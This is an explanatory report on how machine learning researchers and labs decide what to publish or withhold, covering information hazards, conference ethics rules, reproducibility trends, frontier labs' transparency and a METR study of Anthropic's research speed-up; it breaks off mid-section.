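# Publishing machine learning research: industry-wide norms and a single lab's choice to withhold results

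## What does it mean to withhold a machine learning result, and who decides?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers have usually published openly, posting papers online for anyone to read, often with the code behind the results. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) counts this openness among the field's strong norms.

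Some companies and safety researchers now withhold results, which means they deliberately leave all or part of a result unpublished, either temporarily or permanently. A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about what researchers publish, when, and in how much detail. Colleagues uphold it mainly by approving or disapproving of what others do. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, whatever people use them for, while alignment research tries to make those systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A single finding can contribute to both, so alignment researchers may also have results to withhold.

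### The parts of a result

A lab can publish some parts of a machine learning result and withhold others. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, divide a result into the concept or paper, source code, training data, trained models and a system that anyone can run. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, places similar parts on a scale of availability, from a mere idea to a ready-made product. An outsider needs more expertise to reproduce the work when a lab shares less of it.

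Suppose a lab discovers that a language model learns faster when its training texts come in a particular order, which cuts the computation needed for training by a third. The lab tried forty orderings before one worked.

| Part | In the example | What an outsider gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| The bare fact that it worked | "We cut training costs by a third", with no explanation | Knowledge that a saving of this size exists |
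| The idea | The saving comes from the order of the texts | A place to search, with perhaps forty orderings still to try |
| The full method | The formula that ranks the texts, the settings, the thirty-nine failures | Enough for a skilled team to rebuild the trick |
| Code | The program that ranks and sorts the texts | The trick without the rebuilding |
| Data | The texts, already sorted | Cheaper training on those texts, though not on others |
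| Trained weights | The numbers that make up the finished model | A working model, with no account of how the lab trained it |

The lab can release almost any combination of these parts. If it publishes the weights but keeps the ordering secret, anyone can run the model, but nobody else can train the next one as cheaply. If it publishes the paper without the code, competent teams need a few extra weeks to reproduce the method, and amateurs can't reproduce it at all. The fact that cheaper training is possible is the hardest part to hide, because a company partly reveals it by selling a cheaper model. That fact also matters more than it seems to. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards* that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to try to copy it and succeed.

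Researchers already release some parts of a result without the others. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined papers on models trained on satellite imagery, 39% of which came without weights. About half of those (19% of the total) had a public code repository, so anyone who wanted the model would have to retrain it. These figures do not distinguish deliberate withholding from neglect. Whittlestone and Ovadya also note that most labs do not always publish a ready-to-run system, often for practical or commercial reasons.

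A lab also chooses when to share its results and with whom. It can set an embargo, a fixed delay before a finished paper is published. It can use staged release, putting out successively stronger versions and watching for harm in between. Ovadya and Whittlestone also suggest waiting for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique. Finally, a lab can grant selective access, sharing unpublished work only with chosen people, who can later lose that access.

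### Routes to publication

A researcher can make a finished paper public in several independent ways. The most common is to post it on arXiv, a free online repository for preprints, which are papers shared without waiting for peer review. arXiv date-stamps each submission, and its help page, *Submission Version Availability*, lists checking intellectual priority as one use of the public record. Newcomers need an endorsement before they can post in a subject area, but without one they can still put the paper on their own website.

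The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's large annual conferences, allows authors to submit work that is already online as a preprint, so a paper may have been public for months before reviewers read it. Authors can also choose to make rejected papers public on the conference's reviewing site. NeurIPS encourages authors to share code but does not insist on it. Under the checklist reproduced in *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), reviewers cannot reject a paper only because its code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution.

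Companies decide how much to disclose in their own blogs and technical reports. Alignment researchers also post on forums such as the Alignment Forum.

Closing one of these routes therefore does little to prevent publication. If NeurIPS rejected the paper on text ordering, the preprint would stay up, and if arXiv's moderators declined it, the lab could post it on the company blog. Only a decision that binds the people who know the result closes every route.

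Publication is also hard to undo. Authors can withdraw a paper from arXiv, but the full text of earlier versions remains accessible. Developers who publish weights lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A lab that withholds a result can still publish it later, which favours waiting when in doubt. But outsiders cannot check withheld results, and such checks already seem rare in alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence of how rare these checks are, but it is plausible that they are rare.

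### Norm, policy and rule

A norm belongs to a whole field. Nobody enacts it, and a researcher who ignores it loses standing among colleagues without breaking any contract.

A policy belongs to one organisation, which can change it without outside approval. In a 2019 public statement that Ovadya and Whittlestone quote, Google said it generally shared its research but first reviewed the potential for abuse. It weighed the likely benefit against the harm, and considered how unusual the work was and what could limit the damage. A check like this before release is called a pre-publication review.

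A rule is binding if someone can penalize a researcher through law or contract for breaking it, whether or not the researcher agrees with it. Whether a constraint is binding depends partly on the researcher's position. A company's policy can bind its employees through their contracts, but for everyone else in the field it is at most an example to follow.

### Who decides

The author decides first and can technically decide alone, because one person with an account can post a preprint. When a result has several authors, withholding it requires all of them to keep quiet, since any one who is willing to upset the others can publish it. Authors may also be badly placed to see the harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that two pieces of research that look harmless can combine into something dangerous, and the two teams may not know about each other.

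An employer can review its staff's papers and refuse to let some be published. Funders of university research can seek similar control, but in the United States, granting it can make the research subject to export regulations. The section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) on fundamental research excludes technology and software from those regulations if they arise from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a university loses this exclusion if it accepts a contract that gives the sponsor a right to approve publications. Export law therefore gives American academics a reason to keep their work publishable.

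A venue decides only what appears in its own programme. At NeurIPS, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical review. Ethics reviewers comment on the paper but cannot reject it, though the program chairs can reject it in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. Under the conference's code of ethics, authors should put safeguards around models with a high risk of misuse and also provide enough information to reproduce their results, and these two requirements can conflict.

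The state can overrule all of them, but so far it has intervened more over models than over papers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and its legal basis novel. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn it.

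The department had earlier written a general rule that covered model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Any successor would raise the constitutional question of whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the answer is unclear and would build free-speech protections into a licensing scheme either way.

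Law also constrains publication venues. The NeurIPS 2026 handbook at first pointed authors to a US sanctions tool that was broader than the law required, an error NeurIPS (2026) attributed to miscommunication with its lawyers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott and withdrew funding from scientists who wanted to attend. The conference reversed itself after four days. The dispute was about who may submit rather than what they may disclose, but it showed how quickly a venue can reverse a policy when enough contributors object.

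### Information hazards and the two harms

The usual term for the safety worry is information hazard. Bostrom defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". But he writes that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the information is worth more than the harm it does.

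Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard correspond to parts of a machine learning result. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; in machine learning, the obvious counterparts are code and weights. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details because a prepared developer can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

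Publishing a machine learning result can cause two kinds of harm, which call for different policies. One is misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses the result to harm other people, as when a fraudster clones a voice to extract money. Bostrom's closest term is "enemy hazard". Many such people could not build the tool themselves. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that finished software mostly helps people with minimal technical ability, while released models, data and code help those with some. A lab worried about misuse can therefore withhold the code, the weights and the running system and still publish much of the paper. Delaying publication also helps because it gives defenders time to prepare. Computer security researchers similarly give the owner of a flawed system time to fix it before they announce the flaw. Meanwhile, vetted researchers elsewhere, even at competing labs, can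 see the whole result.

The other harm, faster progress in capabilities, requires no bad intentions. Bostrom calls this a development hazard, where progress in a field produces abilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. The most likely users of the text-ordering trick are well-funded labs that write their own code and train their own weights. For them, most of the value is in the idea, and even knowing that it works is useful. Hagendorff's scale, which puts the ready-made product at the top, fits fraudsters but is misleading here. To slow capabilities, a lab has to withhold the idea, and perhaps the fact that it worked, even from competitors who could be given access under a policy aimed only at misuse. No repair ends this danger, so the lab gains only the time until rediscovery, when another group reaches the result on its own.

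Some results carry both harms. Cheaper training, for example, helps criminals as well as laboratories. Bostrom concedes that the line between the two categories is somewhat vague.

### Two motives for silence

Labs withhold results for safety and for commercial advantage. Bostrom's list includes the intellectual property hazard, which is the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its position. The harm falls on the company rather than the public. Navaie's proposed code of conduct for alignment research includes a four-level "disclosure ladder" meant to accommodate both information hazards and commercial confidentiality.

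Outsiders have trouble telling why a lab withholds a result. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing malicious uses, at least one prominent critic suspected it of seeking publicity. Whittlestone and Ovadya, who recount the episode, want established institutions to govern such decisions so that labs cannot cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Bostrom also cautions that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

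Caution and commercial advantage are hardest to tell apart as motives when the worry is faster progress, because either would lead a lab to keep the same idea from the same rivals. The lab's own use of the result is better evidence than the reasons it gives. If it keeps the text-ordering trick secret but trains its next model with it, it has held back its competitors and sped itself up. Commercial advantage is an unlikely explanation if the lab doesn't use the trick either, because it is then giving up the benefit itself.

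## How do disclosure norms in machine learning work, and what keeps them in place?

Machine learning researchers publish openly mainly because other people reward them for it. No central body requires it. Rivals, employers, funders and reviewers each have their own reasons to favour researchers whose work they can read, so withholding a result usually puts a researcher at a disadvantage, even if nobody disapproves of it.

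### Who rewards openness

Researchers give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it public first, and conferences make this custom a rule. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS treats papers that appeared online after March 1 as contemporaneous, so reviewers will generally not reject a submission for resembling one. Earlier papers count as prior work, and a preprint counts as much as a journal article. Suppose the lab with the text-ordering trick discovers it in December but doesn't publish it, and a university group posts the same trick in February. If the lab later submits a paper on the trick, reviewers can reject it as unoriginal, and later researchers will cite the university group.

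A safety review adds to this risk because it takes time. Partnership on AI is a coalition of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) lists the fear of being scooped during such a review among the reasons researchers avoid drawing attention to the dangers of their work. On its website, the coalition also describes a researcher who holds back a discovery for fear of misuse and loses the credit, because there was no way to register the insight without publishing it in full.

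Universities and funders reward publication with jobs, tenure and grants, and they can only judge work they can read. A doctoral student who spends two years on a result that the lab then withholds has little to show the next employer. Funders can also penalise researchers for withholding results. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team whose grant requires it to publish everything, but which realises halfway through the project that parts of the work are too risky to release.

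Researchers cite work they can use, so a group that releases working code makes it easier for others to build on its method and credit it. Companies can benefit similarly by giving away software that many others come to depend on.

Firms that want good researchers have to offer them some of these rewards. Some AI academics hold a second post at a technology company, and a company researcher who hopes to return to a university needs a publication record. Researchers can turn down firms that don't let them publish, which gives firms that do an advantage in hiring. In another of Partnership on AI's scenarios, a talented young researcher picks an employer that has no review process for risky work, because publishing everything is better for a career. The pressure to publish is probably weaker on researchers who plan to stay in industry, where a high salary can make up for lost citations.

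Reviewers can mark a paper down when it lacks the detail they need to check its claims. NeurIPS expects authors to supply that detail. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, asks for less, with an optional reproducibility statement that does not count towards the page limit. Partnership on AI worries that a conference that requires all data to be public could reject a team that withholds its training data for safety reasons. NeurIPS gives authors some protection, since its reviewers usually cannot reject a paper only for missing code.

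These scenarios are hypothetical, and Partnership on AI does not count real cases, but they are believable because everyone in them acts out of ordinary self-interest. Companies also have reasons to withhold results, since secrecy protects a competitive advantage and a nervous manager may block work that is in fact safe. For academics, nearly all the rewards encourage publishing, and most depend on the paper and the idea, because a hiring committee can judge a paper well enough without the trained weights.

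### What researchers wanted in 2019

Researchers' stated opinions follow the same pattern. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

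In one question, respondents rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each respondent rated three of seven parts, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 meant that authors must share the part every time, a 4 meant that they need a very strong reason not to, and a 3 meant that sharing is encouraged.

| Part of the work | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
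| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

Most respondents (84%) chose the top answer for the high-level description of methods, but only 22% did for the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers. Opinion on trained models did vary by region. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave an average score of 4.04, compared with 3.16 for those with a first degree from North America, although each group had fewer than fifty people.

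The researchers of 2019 were fairly relaxed about a lab withholding weights and code, which is often enough to hinder misuse. They were least willing to let a lab withhold its method, which it has to do to avoid speeding up capabilities. A norm against misuse could therefore fit the field's existing habits, while a norm against speeding up capabilities would conflict with them.

The survey also asked about pre-publication review, which Zhang and colleagues defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work with some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change what they published. Respondents were asked to consider the cost and say how far they agreed that firms, governments and universities doing machine learning research "should practice pre-publication review". Twenty percent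 strongly agreed, 39% somewhat agreed, 19% somewhat disagreed and 14% strongly disagreed. The scale had no neutral option, and 6% did not know. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety research or wanted the field to give it more priority.

Readers can easily make too much of the 59% in favour. An hour's conversation is a small thing to ask, and a third of respondents still rejected it. Since so many also insisted that methods always be shared, most supporters presumably expected a review to lead researchers to withhold some code or weights, and only rarely a whole paper.

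The people who replied were also somewhat more junior than those who did not. A third were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents, and they had fewer citations. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias in who responded, but senior researchers, who have more say over what a lab publishes, may think differently. The survey also went out while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, three years before ChatGPT, and opinion could have moved in either direction since then.

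### Attempts to add a norm of caution

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They urged researchers to take seriously the possibility that others would misuse their work, and proposed that the field explore alternatives to full openness. Researchers could assess risks before publishing in technical areas of special concern, and share some results only with trusted organisations that had good security. A central provider could let people use a powerful model without giving them a copy. These were ideas to investigate, and nobody was obliged to adopt them.

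In May 2021, after two years of meetings, Partnership on AI issued six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

It recommended that individual researchers report more in their papers, including what the work contributes, why they did it, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power it used. Readers can use the computing figure to estimate what it would cost someone else to train a similar model, which helps them judge who could misuse the method. It also recommended that researchers discuss consequences with colleagues throughout a project, and that the length of the discussion in a paper match the size of the advance, so an author with a small improvement could cite someone else's analysis.

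It advised research leaders to review possible harms early, while the team could still change course, and to commend people who pointed out problems. It asked conferences and journals to have their ordinary reviewers judge how well authors discuss the consequences of their work, just as they judge how well authors know the earlier literature. A separate panel of experts from several fields should decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish as it stands. That panel could ask the authors to cut a passage, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people.

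Partnership on AI separated the two tasks because authors would stop listing risks if reviewers rejected papers over them. It saw a similar problem in its own advice to write more about bigger advances, which might tempt authors to play down their achievements. It also warned that the process could turn into box-ticking, give false reassurance, or provide criminals with a list of ideas.

Machine learning cannot simply copy computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns the company that maintains the software. When a team learns to fake realistic video, the weakness lies in human eyesight, and Partnership on AI points out that nobody is in charge of fixing that. The team could warn researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one. Checking those claims takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

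Only the sixth recommendation deals directly with holding anything back. The others mostly ask people to write more, talk more or think sooner, which fits easily with a habit of openness. Researchers also have little incentive to follow them. A researcher who adds a careful discussion of harms gains nothing from a hiring committee that counts papers, and some of the researchers whom Partnership on AI consulted thought that consequences were not their concern. A research leader's praise can help someone within one lab, but of the three audiences, only conferences and journals control a reward that researchers across the field want.

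### What conferences require in 2026

NeurIPS tried to use that reward in 2020, when it first required authors to submit a statement of their work's broader impact. Zhang and colleagues report that it also rejected four papers on ethical grounds that year, after taking advice from ethics reviewers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a non-profit that advised Partnership on AI, wanted other conferences and journals to adopt similar requirements, but warned that the statement would backfire if it became an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

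NeurIPS introduced a checklist the next year and a code of ethics in 2023. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* justified the code by arguing that researchers could no longer assume their work would benefit the world.

Under the 2026 rules, authors must complete the checklist but do not have to write a section on broader impact. They should still consider possible harms, and can discuss them anywhere in the paper within the page limit. The 2020 statement did not count towards the limit. An author with nine pages for the main text must now choose between discussing harms and presenting more results, or move the discussion to the supplementary material. NeurIPS does tell reviewers to reward authors who are frank about potential harms, which is close to what Partnership on AI asked for.

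In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their work as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". When the main committee has rejected papers for gross violations of the code, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS can also impose harsher penalties by revoking a paper's published status, telling the authors' employers and passing their names to other conferences. It can investigate after the conference is over.

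These penalties apply only to what the code covers. Its areas of particular concern are safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. Faster progress in AI capabilities is not among them. The checklist for the text-ordering paper could be filled in honestly without giving a reviewer any reason to flag the paper. Cheaper training would even look good under the environmental heading, because it uses less electricity.

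Other venues have similar rules, many of which concern how researchers did the work more than what others might do with it. Under ICML's 2025 guidance, which covered privacy and legal compliance, authors who used copyrighted data were to address this in their impact statement. For 2026, ICML has a research ethics policy and a separate document, *Peer-review Ethics*, on misconduct such as collusion and fake identities. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which apply to a reviewing system that several language-processing conferences share, do not require a section on ethics. Reviewers had wrongly flagged so many papers for lacking one that the organisers had to tell them to stop.

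Conferences borrow these rules from one another. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), which the European conference's organisers drafted in February, was inspired by ICLR's code, and ICLR had drawn on older codes. If one conference wrote a good rule on hazardous results, others might therefore adopt it. For now, they mostly copy general guidance on good conduct.

### What a reviewer can stop

A reviewer's power to keep a hazardous result from the public depends on whether the authors have already posted the paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for preprints. Its main ethics review in 2026 ran from July 6 to July 20, so a preprint posted in early March had been public for four months when ethics reviewers saw the submission. If they found a serious hazard, they could recommend changes to the conference version, and the committee could reject it, but the preprint would stay online.

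Rejecting a paper after its preprint is out punishes the authors without containing the information. They lose the prestige of the conference and a line on their CVs, which may make them more careful next time. The review can still affect anything they have not released. If the preprint describes a voice-cloning method but the weights are still private, ethics reviewers can recommend that the authors vet users before giving them access. Controlling access in this way could provide a large part of the protection against misuse, but it would do very little about an idea that speeds up capabilities, because the idea is already in the preprint.

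Reviewers have more influence when the authors have not already posted the paper. NeurIPS forbids its reviewers to discuss a submission with outsiders or use its ideas before they are public, so a hazardous paper could be reviewed and returned with advice to withhold part of it while only a handful of people knew about it. The authors could still ignore the advice and post the paper that evening. Waiting for review would also lose them several months of priority, so the conference's dating rule discourages authors from waiting, even though its ethics review works best when they do.

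The process also leaves few precedents. NeurIPS does not reveal which papers reviewers flagged for ethics review, and an ethics review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors release it. This protects authors from public shaming, but a researcher with a risky result cannot look up how the committee treated a similar one. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended in 2020 that the field keep a record of papers rejected as too risky, with their subfields and the authors' institutions. Such a record could help researchers develop shared expectations from scattered decisions, though it would need to leave out the details that made the papers dangerous.

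### Openness in published papers, 2014 to 2024

Published papers can be used to check how much these rules matter. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two other leading conferences. They used a language model to check each paper for seven things that help others repeat an experiment, including code, data, hardware and settings. They also verified a sample of 160 papers by hand. The figures below cover the 92% of papers that reported experiments.

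| Share of papers that | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share their code | 13% | 69% |
| Use openly available data | 68% | 91% |
| Do both | 11% | 64% |
| Do neither | 29% | 4% |
| Document at least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

This is a large change in ten years, even allowing for some generous counting. A paper counted as sharing its code if it mentioned a link, even if the link was broken or the code incomplete. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers that others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They based this estimate on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of the seven papers that had shared code and data, and five of the fifteen that had shared only data. They acknowledge that twenty-two papers are a small sample for an estimate about a whole field.

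The conferences' rules do not seem to have caused the improvement. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the other four conferences followed with checklists or guidelines by 2023. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each of the seven items was improving at each conference before and after this change. Improvement was faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. Only the description of hardware improved faster at all five conferences.

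The comparison doesn't rule out some effect from checklists. Once nine in ten papers use open data, for example, improvement has to slow down whatever the conference does, and authors who dislike checklists may have gone elsewhere. But sharing was clearly rising before any conference required a checklist, which suggests that rewards from colleagues and employers caused most of the increase. If checklists did little to speed up a habit that researchers already liked, they will probably do less to create a norm of caution, which would reduce the credit researchers receive.

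Coakley and colleagues also found that the share of papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. Over the same period, industry papers became better documented. Academic papers were ahead on most measures until 2017, but industry papers took the lead in 2018 and kept it.

They suggest that companies may have become more selective about what they publish. The remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, by people who kept the habits they learned at universities. A company may let its researchers publish because the code and data no longer give it a competitive advantage, or because it wants the good reputation that comes from releasing them. Coakley and colleagues add that companies may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products as AI has become more profitable.

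If this is right, both trends have the same cause. The count excludes results that companies keep to themselves, so the average paper can become more open while companies hold back more. The 64% figure measures how much authors reveal once they have decided to publish, not how often they decide against it.

The fall in industry's share of papers is weaker evidence of a retreat than it looks, however, because the share can fall while the number of industry papers rises. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have gone down only if industry's share had dropped by more than about 45%. A smaller drop would mean that companies published more papers than before but university output grew faster. Paper counts also don't measure importance, so a company could keep up its output while withholding its most valuable results.

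Coakley and colleagues want authors to share their code and data by default, and to give a reason when they cannot. In 2024, 27% of the papers used open data but came without code, and readers had to guess why. Colleagues could question a stated reason, even though it might be untrue. Over time, the reasons might also show how often researchers withhold code for safety and how often to protect a product.

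## What do the leading labs withhold today, and why?

The leading labs withhold most of what a rival would need to rebuild their best models, including the training data, the code and, for a time, some finished papers. Counts of published papers don't show what is withheld, so the evidence comes from staff who talk to journalists, academics who grade companies on what they disclose, and outside evaluators whom companies have given access. Most of it suggests that labs are protecting a commercial lead, although safety concerns explain a few cases more easily.

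### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, made its name by publishing breakthroughs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder for them to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's competitive edge.

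The lab also set a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the new process particularly affected papers that could expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Both accounts can be true, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers a year and still delay the few that competitors most want to read.

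A six-month delay gives a lab time to use a result before publishing it. If DeepMind found the text-ordering trick in January, it could train its next model with it and release the paper in July. Its researchers would still get the credit, unless another group posted the idea first.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the change ended an era of openness, and doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold is a poor example of what the embargo covers, since a paper on proteins would do little to help a competitor build a better chatbot. It is a better example of what the stricter vetting could hold back, if that vetting applies to all of the lab's research.

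### Did researchers leave because of it?

If researchers value the freedom to publish, a lab that restricts it should find hiring harder. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, and its figures for DeepMind seem to fit. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023 the lab hired about twelve such people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In 2022–23 the lab made 49% of these hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 that region's share was only 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

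The timing alone does not show that the rules caused the decline. Both comparisons start about two years before the Financial Times story, so some of the decline may have preceded the rules. Research and engineering staff also grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, against 27% at DeepMind. That difference would shrink DeepMind's share of hiring even if nothing had changed inside the lab.

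Nolan interviewed five current and former employees about the departures. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The shift from research to products could have caused both the embargo and the departures.

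Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. None of the three is known for disclosing how it trains its current models, so the people who joined them probably did not move mainly to publish more. Some of the other 40% may have moved for that reason.

DeepMind may well have lost some researchers because of the rules, but these data don't show how many. Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left in 2025, which suggests that a lab can keep its best methods secret and still recruit well if it offers enough money, interesting work or a sense of purpose.

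### What companies disclose about their models

Even when labs hold back papers, outsiders can compare how much they disclose about the products they sell. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model, how they built it and how it affects the world. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that thirteen companies averaged 40 points in the latest edition, from December 2025, down from 58 in 2024.

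The two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed their criteria for the first time and added four companies that all ranked in the bottom half. The new criteria may also explain part of the drop in individual scores, such as Meta's fall from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Clearer evidence of a decline comes from Meta, which published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and from Google, which was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

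The index found the whole industry opaque about training data, training compute (the amount of computation used to build a model), how people use the models, and the effects on society. Fear of misuse could explain some of the secrecy about data, but it probably doesn't explain why ten companies disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, since knowing how much water a data centre uses doesn't help a fraudster. Energy figures might be useful to a competitor, because they would help it estimate how much computation a rival could afford. Some companies may also want to avoid criticism.

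IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. It describes its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it, and gives auditors and other outsiders access to the data. IBM probably has less to lose than OpenAI or Google, because it is not competing to build the most capable model. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company cares about it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. So it seems that each company follows its own policy and that no disclosure norm is strong enough to bring the others up to IBM's level.

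Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index report, found that companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025 and that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size, training time or number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for several of the systems that took the most resources to build.

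Frontier labs have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts, which distorts what the public knows. Reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the largest models may be missing from them, so the plateau may not mean that models have stopped growing. Training compute is harder to hide because outsiders can estimate it independently, and it has kept rising.

Details about training data may be among the most valuable things a lab withholds. According to the AI Index chapter, the model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has almost ninety times as many parameters. OLMo's developers achieved this by pruning the training data, removing duplicates and selecting texts carefully. A lab that knows how to do this well can save a lot of computation, as it could with the text-ordering trick.

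### Chinese developers publish more of the model

Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights. DeepSeek, the best known of them, has also published papers on its training methods. When it released its R1 model in January 2025, it explained how it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the model reason step by step.

DeepSeek released a newer model, V4, in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the company considers V4 three to six months behind the leading models. If that is right, DeepMind's six-month embargo lasts about as long as the lead it protects. An American lab's gain from withholding results then depends on how soon others would rediscover them anyway.

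A company that publishes its models' weights may still withhold other information. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored in the bottom half of the transparency index, and Stanford HAI calls them "quite opaque". Users can run their models and study them closely without learning what data they were trained on or how the company assessed the risks. An American lab may publish a long safety report on a model but never release its weights.

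Both releasing and withholding model weights can make commercial sense. A company that is slightly behind can win users by giving its model away, while the leader has more to lose by sharing. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an opinion piece, treats the Chinese releases as a safety problem because they give anyone access to capable models. It argues that a lead would give the United States time to guard against misuse of such models. On this view, withholding weights is useful even if similar ones become public later, as long as someone uses the delay to prepare.

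### Two choices in November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made different decisions about data on how fast their research was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how Anthropic had let METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR also saw internal figures on training, compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and it called this access unprecedented.

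METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers can check only part of the reasoning. The main public evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

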